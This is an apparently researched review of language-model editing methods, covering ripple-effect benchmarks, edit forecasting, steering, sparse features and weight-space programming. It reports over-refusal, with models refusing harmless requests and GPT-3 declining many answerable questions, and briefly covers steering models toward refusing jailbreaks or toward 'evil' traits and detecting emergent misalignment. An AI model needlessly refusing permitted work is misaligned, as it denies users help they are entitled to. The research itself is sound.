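The last row is debatable. Elsewhere in the paper, Cohen and colleagues describe a rule that siblings share a mother, which would require Prince's mother to change to Carminowe's. *ChainEdit* points out the same difficulty with fathers. If an edit makes two people siblings, either person's father could change to match the other's, depending on who adopted whom, and the edit request doesn't specify which.

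The facts come from Wikidata, a public database. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules and sentence templates by hand for 54 relations, such as "sibling" and "capital". The benchmark has 2,000 edits that add recent real facts, 1,000 that add false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 that add false facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average, all within two steps of the edited fact. Cohen and colleagues scored only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, and only edits that had worked, so a failed edit can't be the reason for a low score.

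They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to turn an ordinary gradient into a local edit. The table gives the scores on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three sets.

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

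The last column is the most worrying because changing one fact about a subject made the model lose more than 60% of the other answers tested, all of which it had known before the edit. A likely reason is that ROME identifies a subject by the activations at the end of its name. When the name opens the sentence, those activations are the same for every question, so the edit affects every question about the subject at full strength. Edits carried over well to aliases, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting.

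Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalisation was 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more connected facts to update. ROME's scores rose with model size.

The baseline left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". It beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. With GPT-3, it averaged between 78% and 90% on the three sets. The comparison is slightly inexact because each method was tested only on its successful edits, and so on different questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 29-point gap.

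The two methods also failed differently. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers from each. With ROME on LLaMA, 20.5% repeated the old answer, 45% were refusals such as "unknown", and 34.5% were other wrong answers or unrelated text. With the fact in the prompt, 71% were refusals and 18% were other wrong answers or unrelated text. Users can notice a refusal but may believe an invented answer.

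### Questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edits on chains of facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the British prime minister. A widely used version of the benchmark has 1,000 cases with two steps, 1,000 with three and 1,000 with four, according to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025). A second part has 1,868 cases, mostly with two steps and each with a single edit. Every case comes in three wordings. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do worse on these tests as the number of steps grows.

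The position of the edited fact in the chain should matter too. Suppose an edit changes J. K. Rowling's citizenship, and someone asks where the author of Harry Potter is a citizen. The question doesn't name Rowling, so the model has to identify her internally, and may do so only in layers after the edited ones. In the prime minister question, by contrast, the subject of the edit is in the question, and the difficulty is in then looking up Sunak's spouse. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests these cases separately on GPT-J, with 240 two-step questions where the edited fact comes first and 359 where it comes second.

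### Spreading an edit to the facts it implies

Later methods have tried to close the gap in two ways. One is to work out the implied facts and edit them too, which is how *ChainEdit* replaced a child's mother after an edit changed the father. *ChainEdit* collected 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata, had a language model judge which were generally true, and used about 180. On the popular subjects in RippleEdits, this raised MEMIT's logical generalisation on Llama 3 8B from 18.6% to 58.7%. The share of original edits that worked fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, though a variant of MEMIT that handles several facts about one subject kept it at 98.2%. Damage to other facts about the subject hardly changed.

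A control experiment in *ChainEdit* helps explain the low starting point. A model might fail to name DiCaprio's new currency just because it doesn't know what currency Syria uses, so *ChainEdit* kept only questions whose intermediate facts the model already knew. Without the extra edits, logical generalisation was still just 19.5%. It reached only 33.1% even when the prompt supplied the intermediate facts, so the edited model usually failed to combine the facts it had.

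The other approach is to train an editor on the consequences of its edits. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) extended MEND, whose second network had been trained only to make edits hold when the wording changed. They applied each edit, asked the edited model questions that depended on the new fact, and adjusted the second network according to the answers.

They also found that simple methods score misleadingly well on RippleEdits. Of the 2,959 questions in their test set whose answers should reflect the edit, 1,373 had an answer that appeared word for word in the edit. Further training on the new sentence raised a small Llama model's score on these from 11.6% to 76.0%, but lowered its score on the remaining questions from 9.2% to 7.8%. PropMEND scored 22.4% on those remaining questions and MEMIT scored 12.7%.

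The method was tested on facts that models know well, using invented people such as Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. One question is what currency people use in the country of his birth. The table shows the share of such questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly. "New" means that the real-world entities, or the kind of fact asked about, did not appear in the second network's training.

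| Method | Nothing new | New entities | New kinds of fact | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

A weight edit can therefore spread as well as a prompt does, but only in areas its editor was trained on. A much larger second network, trained on 30,000 examples, scored 98.5% in the first column and 17.8% in the last.

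*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) gives the clearest picture of both kinds of failure. For each edit, it lists related facts that should change and nearby facts that should not, and measures the two groups separately. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, the edited model gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should change. For 64.7% of the facts that should not change, the model knew the answer before the edit and got it wrong afterward. That percentage is of all the facts in the group, including any the model never knew, so the share of known facts it lost is at least as high. AlphaEdit had the highest rate of loss, 71.2%, so its protection of sampled Wikipedia facts evidently does little for the facts next to the edit.

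Their own method chooses new values for the edited fact and its related facts together. As in ROME, each fact $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and $W$ is the edited matrix. They choose the values that minimise

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

where $o_i$ is the new answer for fact $i$. The first term makes the new answers probable. The second keeps each value close to what the matrix returns already, and more strictly when the key resembles the key of a protected fact, which $d_i$ measures. The third discourages very different values for similar keys, where $s_{ij}$ is large, because a matrix can only separate similar inputs by stretching the difference between them. If the chosen values still fail to produce the intended answers, the program declines to make the edit. It declined 3.7% of the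 edits on Llama 3.

On Llama 3 8B, this gave 72.1% for logical generalisation and 72.4% for relation specificity, compared with 60.5% and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. Removing the second term cut relation specificity to 56.1%, and removing the third cut logical generalisation to 61.2%, so each term seems to improve the measure it targets.

Much of the large improvement in these scores since 2023 comes from telling the editor what should change. When Huang and colleagues gave every method the same list of related facts to edit, plain MEMIT scored 58.3% for logical generalisation on Llama 3. That is almost the same as its score with *ChainEdit*'s extra edits, and about three times its score with neither. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that holding back some related facts would make a stronger test, and that no finite list guarantees the right answer for facts outside it.

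### Forecasting ripples from gradients

A developer who can't list every consequence might still want to know where an edit will spread. Qin and colleagues proposed a score called *GradSim* for this. Let $g_x$ be the gradient of the log probability of the answer to question $x$, meaning the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ along $g_x$ changes the log probability of another answer $y$ by about

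$$\varepsilon\, g_x \cdot g_y$$

If the two gradients point the same way, strengthening one answer strengthens the other. If they are perpendicular, the second answer barely moves. GradSim is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \frac{g_x \cdot g_y}{\|g_x\|\,\|g_y\|}$$

For $g_x = (1, 0)$ and $g_y = (0.6, 0.8)$, GradSim is 0.6, and a small step along $g_x$ that raises the first log probability by 0.1 raises the second by 0.06. Real edits are not small gradient steps. ROME, for example, changes one matrix using a different formula, while GradSim uses the gradient over all the weights. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether GradSim predicts anything about real edits.

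Qin and colleagues tested the score with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, using RippleEdits. They computed it for the original facts, then measured how much the correct new answer gained after the edit. The correlation was positive throughout, with a maximum of 0.85. The points fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed updates. The gap between two such clusters can account for most of a high correlation, so the score may be better at separating successful updates from failed ones than at predicting differences within either group.

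The gradients for "is a citizen of" and "is not a citizen of" were very similar, and an edit to the first sentence moved the second in the same direction. On the question about DiCaprio's language, the edit's gradient was closer to the gradient for the wrong answer, "Syria", than to the one for "Arabic". Similarity scores between English and Chinese were mostly near zero, and edits made in one language rarely changed answers in the other. The paper's conclusion describes all three failures as cases of low similarity, but the similarity for negation was high. A high score is a reason to expect that an edit to one statement will affect another, but the effect may not be logical.

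GradSim did worst on facts that an edit should leave unchanged, where a developer might need it most. In an appendix, Qin and colleagues report no significant correlation for these facts. They take this as a sign that the score is specific to real consequences, but it also means that the score did not predict damage. Part of the reason may be that they measured whether the correct answer became more or less likely, and increases for some similar facts could cancel out decreases for others.

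### Forecasting ripples from activations

In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measure the size of the change and ignore its direction. Their score, CLaRE, needs no gradients. They run each fact's prompt through the unedited model up to about a third of its depth, where causal tracing tends to find the last layers that matter for facts. At that depth, they record the activation at the last token of the subject's name. The score for two facts is the cosine similarity of their activations. Each fact's activation takes up a few kilobytes, whereas a gradient is as large as the model. Computing a CLaRE score was also 2.7 times faster than computing a GradSim score and used about a third of the memory.

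The researchers collected 11,427 facts and picked 1,000 pairs for each of three models. They edited one fact in each pair, then measured how far the logits for the other moved overall and how much the log probability of its original answer changed. The five editors were ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, and PRUNE. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the editors.

| Model | Effect measured | GradSim | CLaRE |
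|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Logits | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL | Original answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | Logits | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Original answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Logits | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

Baser and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 62.2%, which is the mean of the relative gains in 30 comparisons. In absolute terms, the mean correlation rises from about 0.53 to 0.83, far above the 0.27 to 0.39 of the full forecaster for steering vectors. Forecasting the effects of steering was harder, though, because it required predicting the direction of each effect as well as its size.

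The correlations may be lower in practice, because Baser and colleagues chose their pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. Most pairs of facts in their collection have scores between 0.2 and 0.6, where an edit has little effect, so the ranking among ordinary pairs could be much noisier. The results for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. The main results show correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the logit change, but a second analysis, which the paper describes as using the same pairs, finds 0.62 to 0.71. Even the lower figures would beat GradSim, but the accuracy for Llama 3, the newest of the three models, is uncertain.

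Baser and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. That is enough for a developer who only wants to know which facts to recheck after an edit, as long as the correlation holds for new facts. It is a problem when someone uses the scores to change the edit itself. The researchers suggest that editors should protect the facts with high scores. This should help if similar activations cause the damage, but protecting those activations might achieve little if the scores are high merely because two facts have similar wording and similar kinds of answer. The researchers have not yet tested this by building the scores into an editor.

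The CLaRE paper calls CLaRE an indicator of risk because some pairs of facts with high scores barely interact. Editing a model to give London as Denmark's capital hardly changed the probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital, although the pair scored 0.88. Some of the paper's other examples are less reassuring. It describes a log probability change of 2.12 as very small, but a change of that size makes an answer about eight times more or less likely.

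Ripple effects mostly appeared above a score of 0.7. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen scores above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. In Llama 3, the most connected fact, the name of Poland's head of government, does so with only 89. A developer could use these counts to decide which edits need the most testing, though they do not measure actual damage.

Average damage may be easier to predict than damage to a particular fact. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with 352,961 multiple-choice questions at increasing distances in meaning from 584 biology topics. Accuracy fell most near the removed topic and less at greater distances. Each method had a different curve, but that curve was nearly identical across four models, so a developer could plausibly measure a method on one model and expect a similar pattern on another. But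 unlearning removes whole areas of knowledge, and the same regularity may not hold for edits to single facts.

### Too narrow and too wide at once

The same edit can be too narrow, missing facts that should change, and too broad, damaging facts that should stay the same. Huang and colleagues measured both effects. With ROME, 60.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but the model lost 65.9% of those that should have stayed the same. Making the edit stronger or weaker would not obviously fix this, since both groups of facts would tend to change together.

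The mismatch probably arises because the facts that are related in meaning are not always the ones with similar activations. Prince's mother and Prince's siblings are separate facts, but sentences about them share a name and therefore much of their activation. The edit directly implies that Carminowe has a brother called Prince, but that fact is about a different name, which has its own activations. The user chooses the content of a fact edit down to a single sentence, but which inputs the edit affects depends on how closely their activations resemble the subject's.

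Huang and colleagues found signs of this when they grouped edits by the similarity of their keys. Damage to protected facts rose steadily as their keys came closer to the edited fact's key. Facts that should change did best when their keys were moderately close, and very close keys could make results worse when the facts needed different new answers.

This also limits what a similarity score can predict. If two sentences begin with the same name, as in "Ernest Hemingway is a citizen of" and "Ernest Hemingway was born in", the model computes exactly the same activation at the end of the name in both, so their CLaRE score is 1. The score correctly indicates that an edit to one may affect the other, but someone still has to decide whether it should.

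### Putting the new fact in the prompt

An alternative to editing the weights is to store new facts in a database, retrieve the relevant ones for each question and place them in the prompt. This avoids permanent damage to the model, and in the results above, placing facts in the prompt mostly worked better for implied facts. When both the entities and the kinds of fact were new, this method scored 51.9%, compared with 17.7% for PropMEND.

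Prompts also have side effects. Liu and colleagues also asked questions that didn't require the new information, such as what currency the United States uses. Putting the story about Adam Jacobson before these questions lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 86.2% in the first setting of their table, and from 91.1% to 81.5% in the last. MEMIT left accuracy nearly unchanged in both. The damage from a prompt ends when the prompt is removed, but it can affect questions unrelated to the new fact's subject.

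A model may also fail to use a fact in its prompt. On the RippleEdits questions whose answers appeared in the edit itself, the small Llama model got only 36.7% right with the fact in its prompt, compared with 75.7% after a PropMEND edit. Base models of that size follow prompts poorly, and larger ones do better. But GPT-3 still scored only 31% to 69% on logical generalisation in Cohen and colleagues' tests, partly because it declined to answer 49% of a sample of such questions. The phrase "Imagine that" in the prompts may have caused some of these refusals.

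Scale also limits prompting. Li and colleagues found that prompting outperformed AlphaEdit on single edits but not at 100 edits. Retrieval keeps the prompt short by selecting facts, but it has to select the right ones. A search for text that resembles the question about the author of Harry Potter might never find a stored fact about Rowling's citizenship. Systems for such questions often break them into single steps and search again after each, but a mistake at an early step then makes every later search look for facts about the wrong person.

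## Coarse and fine methods tested on the same task

The results so far for steering, training and fact edits come from different models with different targets, so we can't tell from them whether finer methods do less damage. A few studies test coarse and fine methods on the same task, but most of them measure the size of the side effects and not whether anyone could have predicted them.

A fair comparison uses the same model, target behaviour and list of side effects for every method. It also compares the methods at the same strength of target effect, since any method looks harmless when it barely works. For example, Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit, a fact-editing method, to make Llama 2 7B refuse harmful requests. Accuracy on unrelated tasks fell by only 0.5 percentage points, but the refusal rate rose by only 0.4.

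To match strengths, researchers run each method at many settings and plot the target effect against the damage. They can then compare damage at equal effect, or effect at equal damage. Each method should get a similar amount of tuning, because a method with more settings has more chances to do well. Sampling settings seldom appear in these comparisons because few target behaviours respond to them, although a developer can treat looping with either a sampling setting or a weight edit.

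### Concentrating a steering vector in a few components

Steer2Edit, which Sun and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a steering vector to decide which attention heads and neurons to edit. Each component gets a score $g$, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the component's average output. The strength of its edit is

$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

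where $\rho$ penalises large edits and $\alpha$ controls how many components stay unchanged. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the cut-off is 0.16. A component that scores 0.1 stays as it was, one that scores 0.3 gets a strength of 3.5, and one that scores −0.3 gets −3.5, which suppresses its contribution.

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three ordinary steering methods on three goals: refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, preferring true answers to false ones, and reasoning more briefly. They used two models for each goal and measured side effects as lost accuracy on questions about mathematics, programming and other subjects. At matched accuracy, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering method by an average of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in reasoning length.

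An extra test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, allows an unusually direct comparison because steering and Steer2Edit both lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 76.0%. Steering raised the refusal rate from 73.9% to 85.4%, while Steer2Edit raised it to 98.2%.

The table compares Steer2Edit on Llama 2 7B with two steering methods that also act on selected components. ITI shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, and AUSteer rescales selected entries of the activations.

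| Method | Components chosen | Harmful requests refused | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| ITI, moderate | 96 heads | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| ITI, strongest | 192 heads | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| AUSteer, moderate | 100 MLP units | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, strongest | 2,000 attention units | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | Heads and neurons above the cut-off | 88.2% | 28.0% |

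The last two rows have nearly the same target effect, but Steer2Edit kept 12 points more accuracy. Even with Steer2Edit, the model lost about a fifth of its original accuracy. A developer who needed only a 77% refusal rate would do better with moderate AUSteer. Sun and colleagues point out that each method picks its own components, so the comparison can't show whether changing weights is better than changing activations.

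Steer2Edit's gain in safety did not come mainly from refusing requests indiscriminately. The unedited Llama model already refused 60.1% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, and the edited one refused 66.4%. Steering that produced about the same rate of needless refusals (65.8%) stopped only 60.5% of the harmful requests.

On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Steer2Edit reached 97.0% refusals, while accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. Steering reached 79.4% refusals at a similar accuracy, but weaker steering reached 78.9% and kept accuracy at 48.1%. Sun and colleagues give only their best setting for this model, so readers can't tell how much accuracy Steer2Edit would lose at 79% refusals.

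Sun and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. Steer2Edit's first search covered 125 combinations of settings and was followed by a finer one, while ITI's search covered 16 and AUSteer's 32. They chose the settings on separate validation data, which limits the role of luck, but a wider search can still find a better compromise. They did not compare any of these methods with a prompt.

One of their control experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of parts edited. They kept the steering vector and the scores but removed the cut-off, so that every component received some edit. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy on other tasks went from 62.7% to zero. But on Gemma 2 2B, the version without a cut-off was slightly better than the sparse one in both truthfulness and accuracy. Llama's accuracy may also have collapsed because editing every component can make the total change much larger.

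These results concern the size of the side effects. The scores can be used to identify in advance which components matter for a behaviour, but not which other abilities an edit will impair. Predicting that would be hard, because the side effects can change with a small change to the inputs. To build the truthfulness vector, Sun and colleagues had a judge model label 408 answers as true or false, then repeated the procedure with a second judge that agreed with the first on 84% of them. Editing Llama 3 8B with the first set of labels lowered accuracy on other tasks by 3.1 points. The second set caused no loss, but truthfulness improved slightly less.

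### Training, prompts and sparse features

Fine-tuning did badly in Sun and colleagues' tests. When they trained on the small sets of good examples behind the steering vectors, the models often became too ready to refuse, and rank-1 adapters had hardly any effect. *Contrastive weight steering*, which researchers introduced in 2025, uses fine-tuning differently. They train one copy of a model on answers that show a trait and another on answers that show its opposite, then subtract the weights:

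$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_-$$

Adding a multiple of $w$ to the original model strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. If a weight is 0.56 in the first copy and 0.47 in the second, a multiplier of 0.5 raises that weight by 0.045. Whatever the two copies share cancels out, as with a steering vector. The method changes far more numbers than a persona vector does, but the user still sets only the multiplier.

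The test questions differed from those used to build the two methods. Persona vectors were surprisingly weak at changing sycophancy. The weight difference worked better, especially at changing an answer's content as well as its tone. For steering towards "evil" behaviour, persona vectors carried over less well than the weight difference to multiple-choice questions about ethics. When the model reasoned before answering, they also produced more cases where its reasoning and final answer disagreed.

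In another test, the researchers trained a model never to refuse school mathematics questions, then tried to make it refuse harmful questions phrased in the same style. Weight steering worked, but a steering vector built from the same refusal examples did not. Mixing refusals into the training data also generalised surprisingly far, so ordinary training may be enough in such cases.

These results show that the weight difference had broader target effects, which is different from having fewer side effects. The researchers tested for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions and say a full picture would need broader tests of ability. They also tried only one kind of activation steering.

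They do offer some evidence that weight changes can reveal misalignment without anyone having to see a misaligned answer. They measured the cosine similarity between the weight changes from several fine-tuning runs and an "evil" weight difference. With a few exceptions, this separated the runs that used data known to cause emergent misalignment from the control runs. The check needs trained weights, so developers could use it before release but not before training. Like a persona vector, it covers only traits that someone has thought to measure.

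*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a wider comparison of prompting, fine-tuning, steering and *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction and ideally stands for one concept, so a user can choose among many thousands of changes. To steer with a feature, a program fixes the feature's value, rebuilds the activation, and adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

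The benchmark covers 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2. Each method has to work a concept such as baseball into the answer to an unrelated instruction. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose steering strengths and the rest to test them. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

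In AxBench, prompting did best, and sparse features did worse than simple baselines. As the steering got stronger, the models followed their instructions less well. AxBench is fair in that it uses the same models and concepts for every method, but it only measures side effects on fluency and instruction following, so a method that made the model worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with crimes could still get a perfect score.

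Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the sparse features had done badly because of their labels. Earlier researchers had mostly used language models to guess what a feature stands for. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts. If a feature was active in most posts tagged "baseball" and in few others, they labelled it "baseball". They kept up to 50 matches for each forum, steered Gemma 2 9B with those features, and tested whether the text was about the tag.

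The overall scores for several forums improved greatly and came close to the published AxBench score for low-rank adapters, though prompting still scored higher. The comparison with adapters is loose because the published score was for other concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, probably because the new labels were simpler, and adapters might benefit in the same way. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful for production than for research.

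Jørgensen and Hansen's result is stronger evidence about how well an edit's effect can be predicted than about how much damage the edit does. A label based only on the posts where a feature is active is in effect a forecast of what the model will write about when someone turns the feature up, and these forecasts were often right. They had also screened the features by their influence on the output, but removing this step changed little. Autoencoders with few active features at a time worked about as well as those with more. The forecasts cover only the target effect, and only the small share of features that clearly matched a tag.

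### Edits with a stated expectation

Oskin tested a similar forecast on single components of a small transformer. Comparing a neuron's or attention channel's output vector with the unembedding gives a list of tokens the component should promote. Oskin multiplied a component's activation by 2, 4 or 8, changed nothing else, and checked which tokens rose. Oskin made 360 such edits at eight depths in the network.

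At a multiplier of 4, the tokens listed for the edited component rose by a median of 0.89. Tokens listed for other components moved by 0.05 and random tokens by −0.02. In 97% of the edits, the edited component's tokens rose more than another component's. The forecast worked at every depth tested, including the first layer, where eleven later layers could have altered the result.

The size of the effect was also fairly predictable. Multiplying an activation by 2, 4 or 8 adds 1, 3 or 7 times its original value. Doubling the activation raised the listed tokens by 0.30, so a proportional rule predicts 0.90 at 4 and 2.10 at 8. Oskin measured 0.89 and 1.77. The rule is nearly exact at 4 and overshoots by about a fifth at 8.

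These forecasts did predict the effects in advance, but the task is easy. Turning a component up adds more of a vector that points towards the listed tokens, so some rise is almost guaranteed. Attention channels were harder to predict because their activations can be negative, in which case the component suppresses the tokens on its list. When Oskin ignored the sign, the forecasts for channels were no better than chance. The test also didn't cover behaviours that can't be reduced to a short list of tokens, such as politeness.

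Oskin also compared the edit that taught a spare neuron one association with a rank-one edit of the whole matrix, using a simplified version of ROME. Bringing the target token into the model's top ten predictions raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.0016 with the one-neuron edit and by 0.0681, about forty times as much, with the rank-one edit. Elsewhere in the text, the one-neuron edit left the target's rank almost unchanged, while the rank-one edit moved it up by about a fifth.

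Few comparisons match the target effect this carefully, and in this one the edit that changed fewer parts did less damage. But the comparison covered only two side effects, and the task suits a one-neuron edit because the neuron only has to recognise one token. ROME was designed for facts about subjects whose names can span several tokens and appear in many kinds of sentence. Each one-neuron edit also uses up a spare neuron.

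A particle physics study suggests the opposite about the number of parts. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) repaired a flaw in OmniLearned, a transformer trained on more than a billion jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. At the usual threshold, OmniLearned finds 80% of the jets produced by a W boson. Adding a single photon with 0.1% of the jet's momentum should make almost no difference, but it cut the share found to 54%.

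The cause was a mismatch in the training data. One collection of simulated jets left out very weak neutral particles while another included some, so the model had learned to treat such a particle as a sign that a jet came from the second collection.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tried three repairs. They fine-tuned the attention blocks with low-rank updates. They used sparse autoencoders to find the direction that three attention heads use to detect the weak particles, and removed it from those heads' weights. They also gave the task to agents running Claude Opus 5.5, which read the weights and wrote new values without gradient training. The agents could make up to 50 queries and see what a correctly repaired model should output.

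| Repair of the smallest model | Parameters changed | Share of the flaw left | Response to real changes in a jet | Error in a new mass estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.6 GeV |
| Fine-tuning | 63,240 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 5.0 GeV |
| Sparse-autoencoder edit | 1,533 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1.1 GeV |
| Agents' edits, median of three runs | 10,122 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.1 GeV |

The fourth column shows side effects, measured as how strongly the repaired model reacts to real differences between jets compared with before the repair (ideally 1). The edit with the fewest parameters changed this response most, and the agents' edits changed it least. The last column shows how far the added photon shifted the output of a new component, trained afterwards to estimate a jet's mass from the model's activations. The two direct edits removed most of that shift, while fine-tuning removed only about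 half.

The agents' advantage is probably a little smaller than it looks. Each run produced up to three edits, and the researchers counted only the one that scored best on the test jets. The fine-tuning objective also included a second flaw that the agents did not have to fix. On the two larger models, fine-tuning kept 95% and 98% of the response to real changes, which leaves little room for improvement. The sparse-autoencoder edit got worse as model size increased and left 35% and 58% of the flaw in place.

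Fine-tuning was much more repeatable, however. Across three random seeds, its response to real changes stayed within about 0.003 of 0.906. Three agents given the same instructions produced edits of between 142 and 10,267 parameters, and their distance from the desired outputs varied by a factor of three. The size of an edit was not a guide to its quality either, since one with 142 parameters left 6% of the flaw and one with 10,122 left 5%. A developer could therefore better predict what fine-tuning would do, even though it did slightly more harm.

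The difference was clearest in OmniLearned's jet generator, which the agents could not edit but which shares layers with the classifier. On the medium-sized model, two of the agents' three edits repaired the classifier but left the flaw fully present in the generator, as did one of three on the large model. Fine-tuning repaired the generator on all three model sizes. No one could have identified the failed edits from the agents' classifier scores.

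This experiment could have directly tested how well the agents predict results, because they had to state what they expected before every query and compare their predictions with the outcomes at the end of a run. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues do not report how often the predictions were right, but they have published the full transcripts, so someone could still count the correct predictions.

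## Language models that edit other networks' weights

The agents that repaired the jet classifier were doing *weight-space programming*, in which a language model reads a network's weights and writes new values for them without gradient training. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) introduced the idea on 2 November. Its best-known result is a repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that gets stuck in loops. Others have since fixed the same fault with quite different controls, which makes it an unusually good test case for comparing controls.

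### How Astra repaired the loops

Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to edit the model's weights to make it better at mathematics. Astra had a Python session and practice problems, and could use up to 50 *forward passes*, each of which ran a batch of problems or texts through the model. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs Astra's search from the published logs.

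Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair contained an example of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. From the model's activations on these texts, Astra built a loop direction $u$ the same way as a difference-of-means steering vector. This took about 15 minutes.

Astra then edited the second MLP matrix in layers 15 and 19. The edit changes a column $w_j$, the output vector of neuron $j$, to

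$$w_j' = w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the column no longer writes anything along $u$. Applying this edit to every column raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%. Strengths of 2 and 3 gave 43% and 48%, while a random direction gave 12.5%. The final edit used a strength of 6 on only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along $u$ in looping text, and scored 55%. Choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours.

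A strength of 6 reverses the direction, although news reports have described the edit as removing it. A neuron that used to write 2 units along $u$ now writes −10. Syed checked the published weights and found that this formula accounts for almost all of the change.

This edit to 0.016% of the weights raised the score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%. Takehi and colleagues write that the edit lets the model finish answers it could already work out. A second experiment supports this explanation. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra could raise the mathematics score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

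### The gain in instruction following

Astra's task was mathematics, but the edit also raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 21.0% to 62.3%. Takehi and colleagues describe the edit as generalising "out of the box", which suggests they had not predicted this gain before measuring it.

The direction of the effect was predictable from the diagnosis, since a model that never stops reasoning will fail at following instructions as well as at mathematics, and ending the loops should help with both. Its size was much harder to predict, as the edits Astra made with smaller budgets show.

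| Forward passes allowed | MATH-500 | IFEval | MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

The edit from the 10-pass run raised IFEval by 28 points and MATH-500 by 4.4. The edit from the 25-pass run scored slightly higher than the 10-pass edit on MATH-500 but 9 points lower on IFEval. A developer who had only the MATH-500 scores would have ranked the two edits in the wrong order for instruction following.

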